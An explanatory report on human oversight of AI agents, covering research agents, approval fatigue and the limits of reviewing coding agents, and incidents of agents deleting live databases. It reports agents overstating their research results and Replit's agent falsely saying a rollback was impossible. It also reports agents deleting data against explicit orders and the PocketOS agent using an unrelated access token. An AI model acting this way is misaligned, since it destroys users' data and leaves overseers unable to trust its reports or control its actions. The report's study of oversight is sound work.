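Newer agents have nevertheless done poorly when asked for an original contribution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. In this recent method, developed by humans, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the method, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the method's improvement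 and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

Both models' write-ups overstated their results. This did little harm in the test, because Owen and Bye could compare the measured gains with those of the human method, but a manager who read only the write-ups would have got the wrong impression. The test used one comparison method, and a weak result on it doesn't rule out successes elsewhere. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method.

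In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, neither of which had a single number to improve. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with web access, $3,000 for model use and separate computing credits. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

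The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines without help, and the original authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own. Their problems began when early tests failed. The agent on the first question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent on the second abandoned six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then spent the remaining days arguing that no good detector was possible, a conclusion that one original author called "a huge leap".

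More money would probably not have helped. The runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their budgets, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer.

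Unlike Epoch's test, the study by Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the final papers misrepresented their results. But the study has clear limits. It covers two questions, and the graders had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. When they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same problems appeared, though this agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. Stronger models have come out since the study.

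### Why the best-looking result disappoints

Running an agent many times and keeping the best result works well when an exact checker scores the results, but when a human judges them, the result that looks best is often one that the judge overrated.

Suppose an agent produces ten research results and an expert scores each one. Each score is the result's true quality plus a judging error. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is on average about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2 above the mean. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that, and the top-scoring result's true quality is about 1.1 above the mean.

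Picking the winner is still much better than picking at random, and even a perfect judge would have gained only 1.54. But it is a mistake to believe the winner's score, because it overstates how good the result is. If a result has to be 2 above average to be worth publishing, a winner with a score of 2.2 has only about a 10% chance of being good enough. The overstatement grows with more tries. Among 100 results, the winner scores 3.5 above average but is really 1.8 above.

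Equal variation in quality and error is close to what the NeurIPS conference found when two committees reviewed the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the variation in scores was subjective, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. They add that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. METR (2026) likewise warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI research favor successes.

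AI judges have not solved this problem. Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 produce four results per task and used another copy of GPT-5 to pick the best. Together with more careful instructions, this raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points. If the attempts were independent and the judge were perfect, four attempts would raise a 39% success rate to 86%. The shortfall must come partly from tasks on which all four results were bad and partly from the judge's failure to recognize the best result.

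### When replication or better reviewers help

The natural reply is that noisy judgement is a problem people can pay to fix. They can repeat an experiment or ask more reviewers, and averaging several independent judgements shrinks the error. For the best of ten results, the numbers are:

| Judgements per result | How far above average the winner looks | How far above average it really is |
|---|---|---|
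| 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Another option, which takes less work, is to get a fresh judgement of the winner alone. That judgement will average 1.1, so one more review is enough to remove the exaggeration, although it can't show whether another result was better.

The speedrun is a good case for this reply, because anyone can repeat a two-minute training run. METR let six models work on it with up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. The gains of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, about 1% and 1.5%, were real. Checking therefore showed which gains to keep, though even the real ones were small for the money, since METR roughly estimates that people spend $2,500 per 1% gain.

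Cheap replication can also make a low success rate affordable. Suppose an agent makes a valuable discovery once in 15 runs, each run costs $1,200, and an expert needs an eight-hour day to judge each result, at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. Each discovery then costs $36,000, half of it for review. The same money would buy 240 hours of a researcher's time, so it could be a bargain for a discovery that would have taken a team several months. If inexpensive reruns could eliminate the 14 failures before expert review, the cost would drop to about $19,200 plus the reruns.

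This works only if the rerun tests what matters. Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote a script that reproduced every result in their papers, but the original authors objected to the choice of data and the reasoning, which a rerun would not have tested. Judging those took experts days. Adding reviewers helps less if they share a bias, such as a liking for polished prose. If a shared bias causes half of the error variance, even an unlimited number of reviewers can't raise the real quality of the best of ten above about 1.3.

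When only an expert can judge the result, the expert's time may be better spent reviewing the work early than waiting until it is finished. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, with most of their time and money unspent. A researcher who read the plan and the first experiments at that point could have told them to use real data or return to a hypothesis they had dropped. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this kind of review. The agents' weak response to AI criticism suggests that the researcher would have to give specific instructions and make sure the agents followed them.

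## Coding assistants: does approving every step work?

A researcher might need to step in only a few times during a long experiment, but a coding agent can ask for permission hundreds of times a day. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each command or file change. This step approval is very safe in theory, but people who answer the same question all day tend to stop reading it, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it.

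On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

Many users had already stopped approving every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval.

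### Catching a dangerous command

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of plans. Neither figure measures how well users review. If nearly all commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users can also object to a plan for many more reasons than to a command that runs some tests.

Anthropic ran a more informative experiment, using commands known to be dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more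 requests, but the check's rate stayed flat.

Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and testers caught six of those. Testers caught 5% of the commands the check missed and 15% of those it blocked, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

The fall in the share caught from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared much because the code wasn't theirs. A developer whose own work is at risk could well be more careful.

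Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for harm the user had not explicitly asked for. By its grades, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

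This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and people with riskier projects may have preferred manual approval. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions, auto mode would cause serious harm in a larger share of sessions overall.

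Anthropic sells the product and has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The gap in the experiment is still hard to dismiss, because people working on their own projects would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the automated check.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is consistent with the experiment, which measured how people respond to one bad command among many routine ones, not how they review a single change they know is important.

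Independent evidence also suggests that developers often approve actions without much thought. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One kind out of seven was enough to be counted, and the share for any single kind was lower, ranging from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

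Careful code review therefore doesn't protect against a harmful command, which may leave no trace in the finished code. Awareness of the risks doesn't seem to help either. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who didn't). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more casually.

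### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions but continue to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.

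Both can rise because interruptions partly replace refusals. Users who review every action can correct the agent by refusing the next one, but once they turn off approval requests, they have to interrupt it instead.

This switch probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If it did, and sessions in both modes had similar numbers of turns, users would interrupt about 1% of turns when approving each action and 21% when approving automatically. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, or may have learned to notice when something is going wrong.

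Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That seems reasonable, but the rise doesn't show that users would stop a dangerous command. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user has time to notice that an agent has misunderstood a feature, but a command that deletes files may finish before anyone can react.

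It is also unclear how many people watch at all. In Wu and colleagues' survey from August and September 2026, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, but the researchers did not observe them at work.

An agent that stops to ask questions reduces the need for someone to watch it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have been stopping at the right moments.

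### Reviewing the plan or the steps

The 39% rejection rate suggests that people take plans seriously, which is a reason to have them focus on plans rather than commands. However, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) shows in an experiment that people can also make a plan worse.

In one study, 248 people supervised an agent based on GPT-3.5 in six simulated everyday tasks. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started. Others could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent carried out the plan. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

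| Task | No involvement | Plan only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an alarm | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Exchanging currency | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The alarm task started with a correct plan, and participants who edited it often spoiled it. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the plan always failed unless someone split the step. Few participants did this correctly. The trip plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants could fix this only by checking the steps, and even when they did, more than three-quarters of the trips were wrong.

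The averages do not differ reliably, but He and colleagues conclude that involving people in the steps helped more consistently than involving them in the plan. Neither helped people judge when to trust the agent. Three of the plans were flawed but looked orderly and covered most of the request. When participants only read the plans, no more than 21% distrusted any given one of these three.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, yet average plan quality fell. Claude Code's users may likewise reject many plans without improving them. But the study probably understates how well plan review works in real projects. It used GPT-3.5, which is very old, the plans had to follow an unfamiliar format, and participants carried out tasks that someone else had written. A developer reviewing a plan for their own software knows things that the agent doesn't, such as which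 feature they want.

Plan review suits the problems that developers most often step in to correct, because a plan can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent starts work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

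Checking the work between the plan and the finished result can also save time. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming the work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The best spacing between checks depends on how often the agent fails and how long each review takes.

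### Seeing the steps without seeing the mistake

People can look through an agent's steps and still miss what went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses the web for a user and shows each action with screenshots. In one task, 12 people used it to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child, so it guessed, and only three of those six participants noticed.

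The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. Showing more of the process can therefore make people more trusting without making them better at finding mistakes.

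In a final study, the researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, and the flowchart and the list were used with different tasks, so the difference between 39% and 65% is uncertain. The guessed ticket price still shows why an interface should display assumptions prominently, since someone reading a list of actions could easily think the agent had found that price.

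Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy among 36 people working on Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, but other times its code visibly failed a check or had a defect that the available checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic tests or misread the evidence.

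### Does a more reliable agent get worse supervision?

If people look closely only when something visibly fails, better agents may get less careful supervision. This worry predates AI agents. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to take over when the automation fails. Dissanayake and colleagues cite later research in which reliable automation made people complacent and less watchful. Wu and colleagues cite studies showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, as developers are when they start another task while an agent works.

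People who use agents describe the same thing. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another felt that their coding skills were getting rusty. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also found that software practitioners tend to step back as their confidence in an agent grows, and only 30.8% of those surveyed reviewed changes step by step.

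Records of real code reviews are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code, over seven months in 2025. Reviewers approved 30.1% of those pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over this period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

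Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers whose growing trust was justified would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly as before. But a reviewer who finds fewer problems will approve more and comment less. The researchers did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents may simply have improved.

Another comparison suggests that people do better when bad actions are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant as it handled a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment.

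The difference may have little to do with how common the bad actions were. Yan described each action in plain language, while Anthropic's testers had to understand a command. The actions also differed. One of Yan's seven was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of these participants allowed, perhaps because they found it helpful.

A direct test would change an agent's error rate while keeping everything else the same, and none of these newer studies did that. Together with the older research on automation, though, they make it likely that people watch a reliable agent less closely. The outcome need not be worse, because a reliable agent also makes fewer mistakes for people to miss.

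If a share q of an agent's actions is dangerous and the reviewer catches a share c of those, then q(1 − c) of all its actions are dangerous and get through. Suppose a firm's careful reviewer catches 95% of an unreliable agent's dangerous actions, and the firm then switches to an agent that takes a tenth as many dangerous actions.

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Share caught | Number that get through |
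|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 13.6% | 8.6 |

If the reviewer's catch rate drops below 50%, the more reliable agent does more damage than the old one. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, the new agent would have to be about 17 times as reliable as the old one to do no more damage. Greater reliability can therefore lead to more damage, but only if the supervision was very good to begin with.

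Claude Code's users probably had less protection to lose. If reviewers catch 5% of dangerous commands instead of 17%, about 14% more get through, and an agent that attempts 13% fewer offsets the increase. Where human review is already poor, a more reliable agent is almost certainly an improvement.

The type of mistake matters as well as the number. If developers fix the most visible failures first, a larger share of the remaining ones will be silent defects, which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants often missed. People also get fewer reminders to look closely when an agent rarely fails visibly. One interviewee recalled becoming more careful only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

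### Where people should look

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that someone has to judge an agent's actions while it works, because developers cannot list all its possible failures in advance. That is a good reason to check actions during a run, but not to ask a person about every one.

Suppose that one command in 10,000 is dangerous and that reading a command properly takes 30 seconds. A person who read every command would spend about 83 hours reading for each dangerous one, and few people could stay alert that long. In Anthropic's usage study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible. If the dangerous command were always among that 0.8%, the person would have to read only 80 commands, which would take 40 minutes.

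This works only if software can pick out the right 80, because nobody will read an irreversible command that the software labels as harmless. Claude made the 0.8% estimate from limited context, and the figure covers many kinds of agent besides coding tools.

Showing people fewer requests may not make them more careful either. In a second group in Yan's experiment, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participant. Although 70% of the requests they saw were for unwanted actions, participants blocked 53.9% of those actions, no better than the people who saw every request. They spent less time on the task, an average of 120 seconds instead of 142. Since unwanted actions were common in both groups, the experiment can't show what happens when a filter raises the share of dangerous requests from one in 10,000 to one in 80.

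People are better at judging what they want than at spotting a dangerous command among hundreds. A developer probably helps more by correcting a misunderstanding in the plan, answering the agent's questions and checking its assumptions than by approving routine commands. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) suggests having software do part of the search, and tests whether automated monitors can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user.

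The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey seem to want something similar. Asked where an agent should pause, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. They were also asked what would make them give agents more freedom, and more than half of the responses called for limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them.

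Limits that people set in advance don't depend on their attention later, but people may be reluctant to set them. Yan's third group wrote rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about. This group blocked only 40% of unwanted actions, less than either of the other groups, but felt just as much in control as they did.

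A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unwanted actions without stopping any useful ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Their caution is understandable because they did not know what the assistant would need, and the "never" rules that people did write blocked 11 useful actions in total. "Never" rules are best for actions that an agent should not need, such as deleting a production database while fixing a bug.

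## Deleted databases: rare mistakes that cannot be undone

Telling an agent never to change a database protects the database only if software enforces the rule. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, which lets people build apps by describing them in ordinary language, deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Deletions like this are rare enough that a firm may use an agent for months without seeing one, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety.

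### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. SaaStr reports that the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions also required the agent to show every proposed change and wait for permission.

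The agent later wrote that it had panicked because the database appeared to be empty. Language models generate such explanations after the event, so this is weak evidence of why it acted. The damage was possible because the app used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realized.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Both claims were false, and a rollback restored the data. Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes, as The Stack pointed out, but the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation. If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, the loss would have been permanent. He told Fortune (2025) that the right response would have been to challenge the agent's answer.

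The harm was fairly limited. heise describes the app as a demo, though it held real data, and puts Lemkin's loss at around 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company separated test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and announced a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. Under Replit's current rules, the agent can read a copy of the live database but cannot modify the original. It can change the structure of the test database, and those changes reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. A careless user can still lose data, for example by failing to confirm that a change only renames a column.

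### PocketOS and AWS

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate system for tests, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without knowing that it could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone watching to step in. Crane writes that the volume's backups were deleted too, because Railway stored them on the same volume.

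PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by April 27, apparently in full.

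Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. Cursor's written rules against destructive commands did not stop the agent, and Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes that the interface should have delayed the deletion and that users could easily pick a token with too much access. He also points out that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

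The other case is less clear. In mid-December 2025, a system at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, went down for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the agent reportedly had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to review its changes.

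Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. It says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and it denies the newspaper's claim of a second outage. Amazon now requires peer review for access to production systems. It did not say in its statement whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, and it has not released its internal review, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agent's decision mattered.

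### Why a success rate hides the danger

Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is destructive. A run of 50 actions then has about a 0.5% chance of including one, so the agent can still succeed in 99% of its runs. But 200 runs contain 10,000 actions, and the chance that at least one is destructive is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. A company with 20 developers who each start ten runs a day would reach 200 runs in a day.

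Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal rare destructive actions. If an agent takes 50 actions per run and one action in 10,000 is destructive, a benchmark of 100 runs would show no destructive action 61% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 actions, a tester would need about 600 runs with no destructive actions. For a rate of one in a million, the tester would need about 60,000. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take about 3 billion hours of flying to confirm. Safety engineers therefore also try to limit how bad a failure can be.

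Risk is the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity. If a successful run is worth $100 to a firm and a deletion costs it $100,000, a 0.5% chance of deletion costs the firm $500 per run on average, five times the value of a successful run. If the firm can restore the data for $1,000, the average loss falls to $5 per run.

The firm may not know which of these situations it is in. In the expensive case the agent loses about $400 per run on average, yet 37% of firms would complete 200 runs without a deletion and conclude that it earns about $100 per run. An average can also make very different agents look alike. Princeton's researchers keep their safety score out of their overall average for this reason. The score gives a minor violation a weight of 0.25 and the most serious kind a weight of 1, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 2% of runs and one that wipes a database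 in 0.5% of runs would both score 0.995.

Even a correct estimate of the average loss can be a poor guide for a small business. A large company with hundreds of databases can treat an occasional $100,000 loss as a running cost, but a company with one database may not survive it.

Nobody has measured how often current agents make mistakes that cannot be undone. Collections of incidents count failures but leave out harmless runs. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among problems that users of coding tools reported on GitHub. They rated 326 of them high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. These shares probably overstate how bad a typical failure is, because people are more likely to report serious failures than minor ones. Over 65% of the failures occurred during bug fixing or setup, which could mean that these tasks are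 more dangerous or that people often give them to agents.

Even if destructive actions cluster in certain tasks, the chance of at least one in 200 randomly chosen runs stays at about 63%. But a firm that knew which tasks were risky could keep agents away from live data for those tasks alone.

### Live data or a copy

How much harm a mistake does depends on what the agent can reach, so an erratic agent working on a copy can be safer than a reliable one working on the live data. Suppose again that a success is worth $100. A reliable agent succeeds in 99% of runs but deletes the data it is working on once in 1,000 runs. An erratic agent succeeds in 60% of runs and deletes its data once in 20 runs. Replacing a copy costs $5, and having a person check each result from a copy before it goes live costs $20. The table shows the average value of a run.

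| | Losing live data costs $100,000 | Losing live data costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent, live data | −$1 | $97 |
| Reliable agent, copy | $79 | $79 |
| Erratic agent, copy | $40 | $40 |

When losing the live data costs $100,000, the erratic agent with a copy is worth more than the reliable agent with live access, even though the erratic agent deletes data 50 times as often. The reliable agent with a copy is worth still more. When the loss costs less than about $20,000, the firm does best to let the reliable agent work on the live data and save the cost of checking.

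The example assumes that the copy is really separate. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* (September 2026) describes a developer who told an agent to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. In the last, the agent cleaned out a test folder that contained 614 links to the live files. It followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the version history on the same computer, and the developer had no backup elsewhere.

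Some tasks cannot be done on a copy of the database. For example, a customer service agent has to change a passenger's booking in the live database for the change to take effect.

### Five safeguards and their costs

Instructions are the easiest safeguard to add, but the agents at Replit and PocketOS didn't follow theirs. An agent can also lose an instruction. *Replication of Agentic Security Events (2026)*, a review of 199 incidents, describes an assistant whose user had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. The assistant dropped that instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation, and then deleted more than 200 emails. The following five measures don't depend on the agent following instructions.

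**Backups** take storage space and some work to test, and a firm still loses whatever has changed since the last one. They can make a deletion much less severe, though they do not prevent it. A remote backup would have saved most of the 48,218 files. Where a backup is stored matters as much as having one, as PocketOS found. In February 2026, an agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a community for people who work with data, along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the database a day later from a snapshot that the agent could not reach.

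Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested backups by writing 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting far too many rows, and running them on four database systems without any AI model. The minimum backup that each vendor recommends reversed every loss of the data they were tracking. But backups cannot undo the leak of a secret such as a password. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 17% of the 207 incidents and exploits it examined involved such leaks.

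**Separate test systems** would have prevented the Replit deletion. A firm that uses them must pay for a second database, keep it realistic, and have a safe way to move changes into the live one. On Replit, publishing changes can also briefly take the app offline. Separation did not help PocketOS, because the agent found a token that worked outside the test environment.

**Narrow permissions** would probably have prevented the AWS outage and could have prevented the PocketOS deletion. They take effort to set up, and an agent that lacks a permission it needs will get stuck. Crane writes that every Railway token could do everything, while Abdelwahab says that users could limit a token to one project or environment. Crane also objects that a token for managing domains could delete a volume. If the token had to manage the live system's domains, limiting it to that system might not have protected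 the live data.

**Delayed deletion** keeps data for a set time after someone deletes it. Railway's website already waited 48 hours, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted volumes at once. Railway now applies the delay to both and delays deleting the backups too. This would have spared PocketOS most of the weekend it lost. Delayed deletion uses extra storage, and a firm that wants to free up space or erase a customer's data has to wait. It also only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. In at least 20% of the runs that caused damage in Kaya and colleagues' tests, the agent gave no usable account of the damage.

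**Human approval for irreversible actions** would have given someone at AWS or Replit a chance to stop the deletion, provided that software enforced it. The agent has to wait for an answer, but far less often than if a human approved every step. The benefit depends on how many destructive actions the reviewer stops. If one destructive action is expected, as in the example of 10,000 actions above, a reviewer who stops 95% of them lowers the chance that at least one gets through from 63% to 5%. A reviewer who catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, lowers it to 58%.

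The reviewer also needs to know what the action will actually do. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and the agent that deleted the 48,218 files was apparently just clearing a test folder. A person who read only the agents' descriptions might well have approved both. Railway's software could have shown that the volume held live data. Crane wants providers to make a person type the volume's name or confirm by text message, so that an agent cannot confirm the deletion alone.

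As with proof checkers, a second safeguard adds little protection if the same flaw defeats both. At PocketOS, a single token gave access beyond the test environment to both the data and the backups stored beside it. Railway's off-site backups survived because the token gave no access to them.

### Is this ordinary access management?

Amazon's defense has wider support. Companies were losing data to careless staff and faulty scripts long before AI agents existed, and all the safeguards above predate agents too. Abdelwahab notes that Railway's interface treated the agent's request like one from any automated script with a valid token. On this view, a firm should fix its permissions, and once it has, it need not care much how reliable its agent is.

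Kaya and colleagues looked at database deletions at Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, and in all three cases the data survived because of a system that the agent could not reach. They also gave six small open-weight models tasks such as cleaning up a test database or freeing disk space, on nine database systems with their usual settings. Between 0% and 15% of runs permanently lost data, depending on the database system. Apache Cassandra had no permanent losses because it takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table.

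But the same share ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% depending on the model, so the choice of agent mattered about as much. In more than half of the cases, the only loss was a backup copy of one table, and the models are far weaker than those companies typically use for coding. The comparison is therefore better evidence that both factors matter than of how often a leading agent would destroy data.

Agents also make permission mistakes more dangerous. A token with too many permissions can sit in a file for years if no employee has a reason to use it, but the PocketOS agent went looking for one. Kaya and colleagues saw similar behavior when they gave agents only the permissions that the vendors recommend but left an administrator's password in a table. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the password in 20 of the 70 runs in which it saw it, and another, Gemma-4-12B, in 4 of 34. Abdelwahab defends the token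 system but argues that agents act faster than people, have little sense of the difference between test and live systems, and tend to keep going after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help.

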